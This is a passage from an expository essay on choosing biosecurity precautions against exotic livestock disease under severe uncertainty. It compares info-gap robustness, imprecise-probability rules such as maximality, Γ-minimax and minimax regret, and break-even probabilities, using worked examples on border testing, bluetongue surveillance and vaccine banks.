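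Winkler and colleagues' warning about safe-looking figures also applies to a planner who adopts the more pessimistic expert's prior out of caution. In their example, one author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% when calculated with the rule of three's upper limit for the false-alarm rate, and 5.3% with a candid estimate of that rate. The supposedly safe figure made the disorder look about a third as likely as it was. Border officials who exaggerated the false-alarm rate of their tests could dismiss a real infection in the same way.

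### Trying several priors

The simplest reply to the objection is sensitivity analysis, repeating the calculation with other plausible priors to see whether the decision changes. In the inspection problem the best number of tests changes fivefold, but choosing the wrong number raises the expected loss by relatively little. If the planner tests ten animals when the prior with a mean of 0.0002 is the right one, the expected loss is about 63,000 above the minimum. Testing two animals when the mean should have been 0.0016 adds about 68,000. The expected losses under these two priors differ by 2.7 million, so the prior matters much more for predicting the loss than for choosing how many animals to test.

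This is partly because testing has little effect in the example. Even under the prior with a mean of 0.0016, ten tests reduce the chance of an outbreak only from 31% to 29%. The choice of prior would matter more for a precaution that was expensive and very effective, such as a large vaccine stockpile. It would matter even more if losses had a very heavy tail, because the expected loss could then depend mainly on outbreaks worse than any on record.

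Sensitivity analysis works best when the same option has the lowest expected loss under every plausible prior, as destroying all the herds does here. When the best option differs between priors, the planner must either weight the priors, which amounts to choosing a single prior, or find a rule for acting on several at once. Statisticians who work with a set of priors call themselves robust Bayesians, and Troffaes and Gosling note that their models are, for the most part, mathematically equivalent to imprecise probabilities.

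## The case for choosing the option that tolerates the most error

A planner who doesn't trust any prior probability can still compare options by how much error in the estimates each one could tolerate. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory to do this. *What is Info-Gap Theory?*, from his university, the Technion in Israel, defines an info-gap as the difference between what people know and what they would need to know to make a reliable decision. The best option is the one that tolerates the most error before the loss becomes unacceptable.

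The calculation requires a model that gives the loss from each option, a best estimate of the unknown quantity, and a critical cost, which is the largest expected loss the planner will accept. The planner surrounds the best estimate with wider and wider ranges, each containing the ones before. The size of a range is the horizon of uncertainty, h. When h is zero, the range contains only the best estimate. There is no upper limit on h, so the planner doesn't have to specify a worst case.

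The robustness of an option f is the largest h at which the loss L stays within the critical cost Lc, even at the worst value in the range:

ĥ(f, Lc) = max { h : [max of L(f, u) over u in U(h)] ≤ Lc }

Here u is the unknown quantity and U(h) is the range of values it can take at horizon h.

### Reading a robustness curve

A robustness curve shows how much error an option can tolerate at each critical cost. *Policy Dilemma of Innovation* (Ben-Haim, Osteen and Moffitt, 2013) presents such curves for the light brown apple moth, an Australian insect that was detected in California in 2007. Federal and state officials began an eradication programme that included spraying from aircraft, but several University of California entomologists argued that the moth had been there for decades and did no damage to crops.

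The example uses figures typical of the dispute. If officials do nothing, the estimated loss is $1.1 billion a year, with a typical error of $0.2 billion. An eradication programme costs $0.09 billion and should cut the loss to $0.55 billion, but the error is also $0.55 billion, because spraying might fail or do harm of its own. These errors are rough units for measuring surprises, and the true error could be several units. At horizon h, the worst loss is the estimate plus h units of error, so the formula simplifies to:

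Robustness = (critical loss − programme cost − estimated loss) / unit of error

| Critical loss | Robustness of doing nothing | Robustness of eradication |
|---|---|---|
| $0.64 billion | 0 | 0 |
| $1.10 billion | 0 | 0.8 |
| $1.36 billion | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| $2.00 billion | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| $3.00 billion | 9.5 | 4.3 |

The curve for eradication starts at $0.64 billion, its estimated total cost, so an official who insisted on a loss no higher than that would have no room for error. Each further $0.55 billion of acceptable loss adds one unit of robustness. The curve for doing nothing starts at $1.1 billion but is steeper, with each further $0.2 billion of acceptable loss adding one unit. Doing nothing becomes more robust than eradication when the acceptable loss exceeds about $1.36 billion, where the curves cross.

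An official can also start by deciding how much error is credible. If the estimates could be wrong by up to three units, losses could reach $1.7 billion from doing nothing or $2.3 billion from eradication. Ben-Haim and colleagues conclude that anyone who considers errors of a few units credible should prefer doing nothing, although the best estimates favour eradication.

### When the limit is better known than the probability

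The best argument for this approach is that planners often know which outcomes would be unacceptable better than they know what is likely to happen. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, gives the example of a regulator who requires a failure rate below one in a million a year. People who talk about maximising something often have a similar requirement in mind. A stockbroker may promise to make clients as rich as possible, but only needs to beat other brokers. The economist Herbert Simon called meeting such a requirement "satisficing".

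Animal-health agencies have some limits of this kind. England's agency knows roughly how many vets it could call on, so it can presumably estimate how many infected farms it could handle at once. That estimate might be off by a third, whereas the annual rate of foot-and-mouth outbreaks estimated from the German record is uncertain by a factor of 220. Planning around the agency's capacity therefore relies on the less uncertain number.

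Ben-Haim also argues that more data will not always produce a reliable probability, because people change their behaviour when they discover something new, and nobody can know in advance what they will discover. For example, an importer might find a cheaper supplier in a country with weaker disease controls, a change that analysts could not predict from past import records. Choosing the option with the lowest expected loss then relies on a model that could be badly wrong, particularly about the rare events that matter most.

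A Bayesian planner can also account for a limit, by choosing the option most likely to stay below it. But this requires a probability distribution, and the four priors in the inspection problem put the chance of an outbreak with ten tests between about 3% and 30%. An info-gap planner can report how high the infection probability would have to be for an option to fail, and let others judge whether that is plausible. *Info-gap management of public health Policy for TB with HIV-prevalence* frames the question for tuberculosis policy as "how wrong could the model be" while still guaranteeing an acceptable outcome.

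### How many animals to test

In the inspection problem, the unknown is r, the probability that any one animal is infected. Troffaes and Gosling assume only that r is very small, so they use ranges that run from zero to h. Within these small ranges, the expected loss rises with r, so it is always highest at h. The planner can therefore find the robustness of each number of tests by raising r until the expected loss reaches the critical cost.

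| Critical cost | Most robust number of tests | Highest r tolerated | Share of herds infected at that r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 2 | 0.00021 | 5% |
| 1 million | 4 | 0.00043 | 10% |
| 2 million | 6 | 0.00091 | 20% |
| 3 million | 10 | 0.00148 | 31% |
| 4 million | 13 | 0.00216 | 42% |

With a critical cost of 3 million, ten tests keep the expected loss within the limit for any r up to 0.00148, or about one infected animal in 680. With a critical cost of 1 million, the planner should run four tests, which tolerate any r up to 0.00043, or about one in 2,300.

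An official who set a low critical cost in order to be careful would end up testing fewer animals at the border. Expected loss can be kept to 1 million only if infection is rare, and tests find little when infection is rare. A lower critical cost also leaves less money for testing.

The number of tests has very little effect on robustness in this example. At a critical cost of 3 million, a planner who tested no animals could tolerate an r of 0.00143, so ten tests raise the tolerable r by only about 4%. The ratio of the critical cost to the outbreak cost matters far more. Doubling the critical cost roughly doubles the tolerable r, however many animals the planner tests at the border.

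Destroying every herd on arrival would again be more robust than any of the testing policies, because its fixed cost stays within all these limits even if every animal is infected. But a comparison of robustness can rank only the options the planner has listed.

It is also hard to see how a planner would know that 3 million was the right limit. With ten tests, a herd costs at most 181,000 if no infection gets through and about 10.1 million if one does, so no herd ever costs 3 million. An expected loss of 3 million corresponds to a 29% chance of an outbreak from a single herd, which no government would knowingly accept. The argument from known limits is stronger for a limit on actual losses, such as a budget or a number of farms, than for a limit on an average.

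### Surveillance for bluetongue

Biosecurity researchers have applied info-gap theory to higher-stakes decisions than how many border tests to run. *Cost-effective surveillance of invasive species using info-gap theory* and *Info-gap theory to determine cost-effective eradication of invasive species* use it to plan defences against an invasive gecko in Australia. The main example for exotic livestock disease concerns bluetongue, a viral disease that midges spread among sheep and cattle.

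In *Economics of Robust Surveillance on Exotic Animal Diseases*, Carrasco, Souza Monteiro and colleagues (2010) modelled an exotic livestock virus entering the UK. They divided livestock into groups by level of risk and simulated how the virus might arrive, go undetected, spread and respond to control, although none of these steps had reliable probabilities. They then compared how much error each policy could tolerate before losses from an outbreak became unacceptable.

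Relying on farmers to report signs of disease was very robust, and so was vaccinating animals in high-risk regions. Without a vaccine, concentrating surveillance in the high-risk region remained robust even if officials did not know how far the region extended and detected few of the infections there. Surveillance at the same intensity everywhere was generally not robust, unless midges moved between the regions very often.

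In the journal version of the study, published in *Preventive Veterinary Medicine* in 2012, vaccinating the whole population ranked first wherever a vaccine was available. Without a vaccine, farmers' reports of clinical signs were again very robust. The earlier version had recommended vaccinating in high-risk regions. The recommendation perhaps widened because a planner who vaccinates every animal does not need to know where those regions are.

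The ranking is plausible for reasons that don't depend on info-gap theory. Vaccination protects animals wherever the virus enters and however late officials notice it, if the vaccine matches the serotype. Farmers see their animals every day and can report an illness that no laboratory is testing for. In Berlin, the owner of the buffalo brought the outbreak to light. Farmers' reports would be much less useful if a strain caused few visible signs or if farmers feared losing their herds.

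The study assumes a vaccine is available. A government has a harder problem if it must decide whether to pay for a stockpile years in advance, before it knows which serotype will arrive. The most robust policy can also change with the critical loss, as it did for the moth, so a ranking of policies at one critical loss may not hold for a government with a tighter budget.

### Whether robustness is worst-case reasoning

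The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, a persistent critic of info-gap theory, argues in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) that its robustness model is a simple instance of maximin, the rule that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Under maximin, a planner picks the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Sniedovich complains that info-gap researchers present their approach as distinct and ignore existing research on robust optimisation.

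He is right about the mathematics. The robustness formula uses only the worst loss in each range, and plotting that loss against h gives the robustness curve with the axes swapped. A worst-case planner chooses h and reads off the loss, while an info-gap planner chooses the acceptable loss and reads off h. Troffaes and Gosling prove a related result, that under mild conditions info-gap leads to the same choice as Γ-minimax, which minimises the worst expected loss over a set of probability distributions.

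Ben-Haim and colleagues reply that a worst-case planner has to know what the worst case is, which is usually unrealistic when even typical cases are poorly understood. An info-gap planner only needs to know which outcomes are acceptable.

The inspection problem shows the practical difference. It has a worst case because a probability cannot exceed one, although according to Technion this bound comes from the definition of probability and contains no information about the disease. Among the testing policies, a planner who guarded against every possible r would test about 35 animals, at a cost of about 1.2 million per herd, and could guarantee an expected loss of at most 7.2 million. This means preparing for an r of about 0.9%, at which nearly 90% of herds are infected. With a critical cost of 3 million, an info-gap planner would avoid this extreme and run ten tests.

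But the info-gap planner has also judged how bad r could be. At a critical cost of 3 million, no number of tests can tolerate an r above 0.00148, so choosing the ten-test policy means accepting that r is probably lower. A worst-case planner who considered values of r up to 0.00148 would choose the same policy. The defenders' reply therefore shows that the two planners start from different inputs, which matters if one input is easier to obtain, but not that they reason differently.

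### Searching outward from a poor estimate

Critics also object, more seriously, that the planner widens the ranges from the best estimate only until the option first fails, so values beyond that point don't affect its robustness. Under severe uncertainty, the estimate may be little better than a guess and could be far from the truth. In *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*, Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013) list sensitivity to initial estimates and the localised nature of the analysis among their four main concerns about using info-gap theory in ecology.

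The first of these concerns largely doesn't apply to the inspection problem. If the ranges were centred on an r of 0.0004 or 0.001 instead of starting at zero, ten tests would still be the most robust option at a critical cost of 3 million, because they would still tolerate the highest r. Moving the centre changes the robustness of every option by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. This holds whenever there is one unknown quantity, higher values are always worse over the relevant range, and all the options share one estimate.

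The second concern does apply. The next table shows where each policy's expected loss is above 3 million, over all possible values of r.

| Animals tested | Expected loss exceeds 3 million when r is between |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.143% and 100% |
| 1 | 0.144% and 71% |
| 10 | 0.148% and 12% |
| 25 | 0.131% and 5.5% |

Testing 25 animals fails over only about 5% of the possible values of r, because heavily infected herds are easy to detect, while testing one animal fails over about 70% of them. Yet info-gap theory ranks testing one animal higher, because it first fails at r = 0.144%, whereas testing 25 first fails at r = 0.131%.

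The ranking is sensible if r is almost certainly small, as it should be for animals with valid health certificates. But the planner is then relying on a belief about which values of r are likely. Hayes and colleagues also list the ad hoc introduction of plausibility among their concerns, and the inspection problem is an example of it. A planner who had no idea whether r was 0.1% or 10% would have no good reason to rank one test above 25.

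A recent medical example has the same weakness. In *Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence*, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2024) consider a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for a disease with an estimated prevalence of 15%. The best estimate is that a person who tests positive has a 61% chance of having the disease. They find that 46% is a more robust answer than 61% if a doctor can accept an error of more than 29 percentage points.

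With an acceptable error of 30 points, an answer of 46% is good enough for any prevalence from 2% to 26%, and an answer of 61% is good enough for any prevalence from 5% to 54%. The range for 61% is twice as wide, but that answer ranks second only because the nearer end of its range is 10 points from the estimated prevalence of 15%, compared with 11 points for the 46% answer. A doctor who distrusted the estimate would have little reason to choose between the answers based on that one-point difference.

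Sniedovich suggests ignoring a very poor estimate and choosing the option that tolerates the highest value of the unknown quantity. His example in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* is a manager who must decide how many surveys to run without finding an invasive species before declaring it eradicated. Each extra survey costs money and so lowers the probability of the species' survival that the manager's budget can tolerate, which makes a single survey the most robust choice.

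This advice can lead to a bad choice. Suppose each survey costs 1 unit, wrongly declaring a species gone costs 100, and the manager can accept an expected total of 11. One survey meets that limit if the chance that the species is still present is at most 10%, and five surveys meet it if the chance is at most 6%, so the advice favors one survey. But repeated surveys that find nothing are evidence that the species has gone. If the estimated chance that it is still present is 20% after one clear survey and 2% after five, the expected totals are 21 and 7, and only five surveys meet the limit. Even poor estimates can contain useful information about how the options differ.

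### The size of the errors

Hayes and colleagues' objections apply more strongly to the moth example than to the inspection problem, because each policy in the moth example has its own estimate and its own unit of error. Halving the unit for eradication, from $0.55 billion to $0.275 billion, moves the point where the curves cross from $1.36 billion to $2.33 billion. An official with a limit of $2 billion would then switch from doing nothing to eradication. A new programme has no past variation to measure, so its unit has to come from expert judgement. Hayes and colleagues describe such choices as arbitrary.

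Hayes and colleagues also find that ecologists who use info-gap theory concentrate almost entirely on uncertain parameters, and typically ignore doubts about the model's structure and the links between parameters. In the inspection problem, only r is uncertain. If an outbreak cost 20 million instead of 10 million, the highest r that ten tests could tolerate would fall from 0.00148 to 0.00067. The planner could treat the outbreak cost as uncertain too, but would then have to decide how large an error in cost was equivalent to a given error in r. Hayes and colleagues see strengths in the theory, but advise against making it the default method for severe uncertainty.

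### Whether robust options are more likely to succeed

Ben-Haim's most ambitious reply is that a more robust option is often also more likely to meet the requirement, so a planner could often choose the likelier option without calculating a probability. He cites evidence that robust strategies are widespread among foraging animals and in financial markets, where competitors would soon eliminate those that chose badly.

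The evidence from foraging animals is not very relevant to exotic disease. Animals forage every day, and those that choose badly leave fewer offspring. A country may face a major foot-and-mouth outbreak once or twice in a century, and outbreaks that happen so rarely are too few to reveal which policies are bad.

The mathematical argument is stronger, but it has conditions. In the inspection problem, doing ten tests meets the 3 million limit at every value of r where doing none does, and at some others too. Ten tests are therefore at least as likely as none to meet the limit under any probability distribution for r. This guarantee doesn't apply when comparing one test with 25, because each meets the limit at some values of r where the other fails.

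For the moth, the more robust policy is guaranteed to be at least as likely to succeed as the other only if errors follow the same pattern under both. For instance, a loss three units above the estimate would have to be equally likely whether officials sprayed or did nothing. A new programme could easily have a greater chance of a loss far above the estimate, and the choice of units would not correct for that.

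Ben-Haim and colleagues let officials include probabilities by weighting groups of experts according to their credibility. Suppose officials give a weight of 70% to the experts who consider the moth harmless, and 15% each to those who think eradication would work and those who think it would not. Eradication then has a slightly higher estimated total cost than doing nothing and a larger error, so doing nothing is more robust at every critical loss above its own estimate. With weights of 20%, 40% and 40%, the curves cross again, and which option is more robust depends on the critical loss. An official who knows exactly what loss is acceptable may still need to decide how much to believe each group.

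## The case for working with a range of probabilities

Weights of 70%, 15% and 15% for three groups of experts look more exact than the knowledge behind them. The statistician Peter Walley argued that a planner with little evidence should not have to settle on a single probability distribution. It is better to work with all the distributions that the evidence leaves open. Walley wrote in 1991 that "there are limits to the power of reason" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, 2014).

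One argument for using a range is that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. If a coin has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses, the chance of heads next time is about 50%. A Bayesian who knows nothing about a second coin would usually say 50% for that too. Similarly, a planner might put the annual chance of an incursion at 5% both for a disease that has arrived five times in a century and for one known only from a few reports abroad. Bayesians reply that their model does record the difference, because the second estimate would move further when new data came in. But a planner who minimises expected loss today would still pay the same for protection against either disease.

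Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, begin with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A correct bet on the colour of a ball wins $100, and many people prefer to bet on urn A whichever colour they have to back. No single probability explains this, because they would have to think that red and black each have less than a 50% chance in urn B, yet the two chances must add up to 100%. The preference makes sense if they think the share of red balls in urn B could be anything from, say, 25% to 75%, and value each bet at its lowest expected payout. A bet on either colour is then worth $50 from urn A and $25 from urn B.

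Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) proved that people choose in this way if and only if their preferences satisfy five axioms. Three of these are standard. The fourth weakens a standard independence axiom, which is closely related to Savage's sure-thing principle. Under the weaker version, mixing two options with a third must preserve their ranking only if the third has a fixed payoff. The fifth, uncertainty aversion, holds that a random mix of two equally good options is at least as good as either. For example, tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to back in urn B gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, which is better than the worst case for either colour.

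A person who satisfies these axioms must still be able to rank any two options. Many supporters of imprecise probabilities drop that requirement because the evidence may be too limited to say which option is better.

### Lower and upper expectations

Suppose a ministry considers only two outcomes for next year, an incursion or none, and the evidence supports any incursion probability p from 2% to 10%. An incursion would cost £100 million if the ministry did nothing, so the expected loss from doing nothing is between £2 million and £10 million. These two figures are the lower and upper expectations of the loss. In general, for a loss L and a set M of distributions:

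Lower expectation of L = min of E_P(L) over all P in M

Upper expectation of L = max of E_P(L) over all P in M

The ministry could also pay £2 million for a small vaccine bank that halves the damage, £5 million for a large one that cuts it by 90%, or £9 million to vaccinate every herd and prevent all the damage. The table gives the losses in millions of pounds.

| Option | Loss with no incursion | Loss with an incursion | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Largest regret |
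|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Small vaccine bank | 2 | 52 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Large vaccine bank | 5 | 15 | 5.2 | 6 | 3.2 |
| Vaccinate every herd | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

### Three rules for choosing

Γ-minimax picks the option with the lowest maximum expected loss across the set of distributions. Here that is the large vaccine bank, whose expected loss is at most £6 million. The rule always gives an answer, but the planner has to accept that it is based on the least favourable distribution in the set.

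Maximality discards an option only if a single alternative has a lower expected loss under every distribution in the set. It rules out vaccinating every herd, which costs £9 million, because the large bank never has an expected loss above £6 million. The other three options remain because each has the lowest expected loss for some values of p. Doing nothing is best if p is below 4%, the small bank if p is between 4% and 7.5%, and the large bank above that. The planner then has to choose among them on other grounds.

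Maximality can rule out an option even when its range of expected losses overlaps with another's. If a second supplier offered the same small bank for £1 million more, its expected loss would run from £4 million to £8 million, which overlaps with the first supplier's £3 million to £7 million. A planner who compared only the ranges would keep both offers. Under maximality, the planner compares the offers at each value of p and rejects the second because it is always £1 million worse.

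Under minimax regret, a planner chooses the option whose largest shortfall from the best option is smallest. When p is 2%, the best option is to do nothing, with an expected loss of £2 million. When p is 10%, the best option is the large bank, with an expected loss of £6 million. The small bank is never more than £1 million worse than the best option, so the planner would choose it. The planner needs a full list of the alternatives, since regret depends on what else was possible.

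Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, notes that people sometimes confuse minimax regret with the worst-case rule, although the two agree only in special cases. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) points out that both give the Bayesian answer if the set contains just one distribution. At the other extreme, the ministry might know only that p is between 0% and 100%. Γ-minimax would then have the ministry vaccinate every herd, which has the lowest worst-case loss, £9 million. Minimax regret would choose the large bank, which is never more than £6 million worse than the best option. Maximality would keep all four options, because each beats each of the others at some value of p.

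### How many animals to test

Troffaes and Gosling applied maximality to the herd of 250 imported animals. Their set contains every distribution for the infection probability r that stays between zero and a limit h. Some of these distributions put all their weight on a single value, so one policy beats another only if its expected loss is lower at every r in the range. To find the survivors, they calculated a margin for each number of tests m:

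Margin of m = min over rivals m′ of { max over r in [0, h] of [L(m′ | r) − L(m | r)] }

The inner part is the policy's largest advantage over a given rival, and the outer part selects the rival against which that advantage is smallest. A policy survives if its margin is zero or more. With h at 0.00148, the margins are as follows.

| Animals tested | Margin |
|---|---|
| 0 | −900 |
| 1 | 1,100 |
| 5 | 9,100 |
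| 9 | 2,200 |
| 10 | 100 |
| 11 | −1,900 |
| 15 | −30,100 |

Every number of tests from one to ten remains an option, because each is the cheapest policy at some r in the range. Ten tests are always better than eleven, because even at the top of the range the eleventh would cost about 1,900 more than it saved.

The surviving policies differ less than they might appear to from the list. Using ten tests instead of one raises the expected loss by about 82,000 if no animals are infected and lowers it by about 75,000 if r is 0.00148. Γ-minimax selects ten tests because the expected loss is highest at the top of the range, while minimax regret selects five.

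Testing no animals is ruled out only because of the odd cost formula, which makes testing one animal at least 900 cheaper than testing none at every r. With more natural prices, testing none would be the cheapest policy at very low values of r, so it would remain an option too. The result therefore does not show that a border service should always test at least one animal.

### Why info-gap choices survive

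Ten tests was also the info-gap choice at a critical cost of 3 million, which is where the limit of 0.00148 came from. Troffaes and Gosling proved two theorems that explain the match. They use a family of sets of distributions M(h) that grows with the horizon h, so each set contains all the smaller ones. Two definitions are needed:

W(d, h) = max of E_P[L(d)] over all P in M(h)

L\*(h) = min of W(d, h) over all options d

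W is the worst expected loss from option d at horizon h, and L\* is the lowest worst expected loss that any option can achieve there. The first theorem says when the most robust option at a critical cost Lc is also the Γ-minimax option:

**Theorem 1.** If L\*(h) = Lc and ∂₊L\*(h) > 0, then the options with the largest robustness ĥ(d, Lc) are exactly those with the smallest W(d, h).

The symbol ∂₊ is the right derivative, the rate at which L\* rises as h increases from its current value. The first condition means that at least one option has a worst expected loss within Lc at horizon h. The second means that no option does at any larger horizon. The most robust options are therefore those whose worst expected loss stays within Lc up to exactly h, and these have the lowest worst expected loss at h.

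**Theorem 2.** If ∂₊L\*(h′) > 0 for every h′ from 0 to h, then every info-gap choice d at a critical cost of L\*(h′) is maximal over M(h). That is, for every rival d′, the maximum of E_P[L(d′) − L(d)] over P in M(h) is at least zero.

A Γ-minimax option is always maximal, because a rival with a lower expected loss under every distribution would also have a lower worst expected loss. Adding distributions to the set cannot rule the option out, because a rival would have to do better under those as well.

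Troffaes and Gosling give a counterexample for each condition of the first theorem. In one, the worst expected loss from option 1 is h up to a horizon of 1 and 3 + h beyond it, and option 2's is always 1 higher. With a critical cost of 3, both options stay within the limit up to a horizon of 1 and exceed it beyond that, so info-gap theory ranks them equally, while Γ-minimax selects option 1. The first condition fails because L\* jumps from 1 to above 4 and never equals 3. A jump like this could occur if trading partners banned a country's meat exports once an outbreak passed a certain size.

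In the other counterexample, the worst expected loss stays at zero up to a horizon of 1 for option 1 and up to 2 for option 2, then rises. At a horizon of 1, Γ-minimax ranks the two options equally. Info-gap theory, with a critical cost of zero, picks option 2 because its worst expected loss stays at zero up to a larger horizon. The second condition fails because L\* is flat. Troffaes and Gosling think any reasonable person would agree with Γ-minimax in the first case and with info-gap theory in the second.

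The conditions are mild. An earlier version by Troffaes and Gosling required every option's worst expected loss to rise strictly with h, but the final version requires this only of the lowest of these losses. In the inspection problem, gradually raising the critical cost to 3 million produces each number of tests from one to ten in turn, which together make up the whole maximal set. In other problems, the method may miss some maximal options but can still save work. Directly checking 251 policies for maximality takes up to 62,750 comparisons, according to a formula in Troffaes's *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018).

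### Too many options left open

Critics often object that maximality can leave a planner with no decision. An official who asks how many animals to test and is told "between one and ten" may feel no better off. The philosopher Jon Williamson argues that imprecise probabilities lead to paralysis for this reason. Defenders of imprecise probabilities reply that if the evidence does not show which of two options is better, a method that ranks them must be relying on something other than the evidence.

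The planner can also apply a second rule to the options that remain. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a preference objectively rational if every distribution in the set supports it, and subjectively rational if it follows from comparing each option's worst expected utility over the set. A border service could use the first standard to rule out testing more than ten animals, then use the second to settle on ten. It would at least know which part of its decision rested on the evidence and which on caution.

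Even a very wide range of probabilities can rule out some options. Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman (2021), in *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs*, studied the marmorkrebs, an invasive crayfish that reproduces by cloning and was found in Sweden in November 2012. Officials removed 12 of them, and trial fishing the next summer caught none. The analysis used a prior probability of 10% to 90% that some had survived, and experts thought the fishing had a 10% to 50% chance of detecting any survivors. This put the probability that crayfish remained after the fishing between about 5% and 89%. The analysis also used a range of values for the trade-offs between cost, feasibility and environmental harm.

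Sahlin and colleagues compared six options and found that dredging and sieving the drained site, using a biocide, and raising the pH were bad choices across all these ranges, even though the experts had judged the biocide certain to work. The officials still had to choose between doing nothing and milder measures. They did nothing, and nobody had reported another marmorkrebs in Sweden by the time of the study.

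The philosopher Adam Elga raised a harder problem, using two bets on a coin. In animal-health terms, suppose that one of two serotypes is certain to arrive, but the ministry has no idea which. A supplier offers a contract that would save £15 million if the first serotype arrives and waste £10 million if the second does. Later, another supplier offers the reverse. The expected saving from each contract ranges from −£10 million to £15 million, so maximality allows the ministry to refuse each one, even though signing both would save £5 million whichever serotype arrived.

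Elga concluded that rational people should have precise probabilities. *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* is one of several attempts to answer him. Chandler argues that at least one version of the imprecise model, though not every version, satisfies a slightly weaker form of Elga's requirement. Elga has since acknowledged that some decision rules for imprecise probabilities do forbid refusing both bets. For a ministry, the simplest answer is to compare whole packages of measures. This rules out refusing both contracts, because signing both is better under every distribution. The problem remains if separate teams handle the contracts, or if nobody expected the second offer.

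### Too much caution

Γ-minimax has the opposite weakness. It always gives an answer, but may base it on a single extreme case. In the inspection problem, a planner who thinks r could be anything from zero to 0.00148 runs the same ten tests as one who is certain it is 0.00148. Evidence that r is probably much lower doesn't affect the number of tests unless it changes the top of the range.

Under the worst-case rule, a planner can also spend money where it does little good. Suppose a ministry can afford a vaccine against only one of two strains. The first strain would cause £500 million of damage, or £490 million with a vaccine. The second would cause £200 million, or £50 million with a vaccine. If either could arrive, a worst-case planner buys the vaccine for the first strain, saving £10 million in the worst case and giving up a possible saving of £150 million. A planner using minimax regret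 buys the other vaccine. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) favours minimax regret because it focuses on cases where the choice of policy matters, not on losses that no policy can avoid.

Troffaes gives an example in which the Γ-minimax choice is not the best option under any distribution in the set. A coin has between a 28% and a 70% chance of landing heads. One bet pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a third pays 2.35 either way. The third has the best worst-case expectation. But a person who picked the first bet with 20% probability and the second with 80% would expect 2.4 whichever way the coin landed. A stricter rule called E-admissibility avoids this problem by keeping only options that are best under at least one distribution.

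Minimax regret can also lead a planner to divide resources between options. Suppose an existing vaccine protects 60% to 70% of animals and a new one protects 50% to 90%. A worst-case planner would use only the existing vaccine, because it protects at least 60% of animals and the new one might protect only 50%. But using only the existing vaccine could protect 30 percentage points fewer animals than using the new one, and using only the new vaccine could protect 20 points fewer than using the existing one. A planner who can split the herds should, by Manski's formula, give 60% of them the new vaccine, which limits the largest regret to 12 points.

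Defenders of Γ-minimax can reply that it uses only the distributions the planner finds credible, so the planner need not prepare for every conceivable disaster. This makes the choice of which distributions to include very important.

### Where the range should end

The limits of the set of distributions are a judgement, and in the inspection problem they determine how many policies remain. If the upper limit for r is 0.00091, only policies of one to six tests remain, and if it is 0.00216, policies of one to thirteen do. A sharp limit is also hard to defend, because a planner who sets it at 0.00148 takes full account of that value but ignores 0.00149.

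Manski accepts that the set of possibilities is subjective, but says it should not be arbitrary and that researchers can partly base it on data and plausible theory. A limit is also easier to discuss than a full prior. Two officials who disagree about whether r is more likely to be 0.0004 or 0.0008 may still agree that it is below 0.002. If they choose too wide a range, maximality will keep some unnecessary options, but it won't discard any that a narrower range would have kept.

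A more technical problem, which philosophers call belief inertia, is that a planner who starts with too little information may never learn anything. Troffaes and Gosling's set includes a distribution that puts all its probability on r = 0.00148, and no amount of data can change that distribution. If r really were 0.00148, the chance of finding 5,000 healthy animals in a row would be only 0.06%, assuming perfect tests and independent infections. Yet after such a run, the upper limit would still be 0.00148.

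Walley's answer was to use nearly uninformative sets. For example, the set could contain Beta priors with any mean between 0 and 1, each carrying as much weight as a sample of two animals. After 800 healthy animals, the mean of r would be at most 2/802, or 0.25%, and after 5,000 it would be at most 0.04%. The planner then has to choose the weight of the priors, and a weight of one animal instead of two would roughly halve both limits.

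New data can also lead a Γ-minimax planner to abandon an earlier plan. With a single prior, the best plan for responding to each possible test result is still best once the result arrives, but *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) explains that this may not hold with a set of priors. Before the test, the planner guards against the distribution that is worst for the plan as a whole, but a different distribution may be worst given the result. A ministry that uses Γ-minimax therefore has to decide in advance whether to stick to its plan or choose afresh after each result.

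## The case for break-even tests and decisions taken in stages

A ministry can sometimes decide on a precaution without settling on a probability of an outbreak, or even a range. It calculates how likely an outbreak would have to be for the precaution to pay for itself, then asks whether the true probability is above or below that figure. Supporters of this approach also favour spending first on capacity that works against many diseases, then committing more money in stages as the ministry learns more.

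### The break-even probability

The calculation needs only two numbers:

Break-even probability = yearly cost of the precaution / loss avoided if an outbreak happens

Suppose £10 million a year would pay for extra vets and laboratory staff, who would cut the damage from a major outbreak by a quarter. The UK's risk register puts such damage at hundreds of millions to billions of pounds, so the table uses £0.5 billion to £6 billion.

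| Damage from an outbreak | Loss avoided | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| £0.5 billion | £125 million | 8% a year |
| £2 billion | £500 million | 2% a year |
| £6 billion | £1.5 billion | 0.7% a year |

The register gives the probability of a major foot-and-mouth outbreak as at most 5% over five years, or about 1% a year. If an outbreak would cost £2 billion or less, foot-and-mouth disease alone would not justify the extra staff. If it would cost £6 billion, the staff would be worth paying for at any annual probability above 0.7%, but the register doesn't show whether the true probability is that high.

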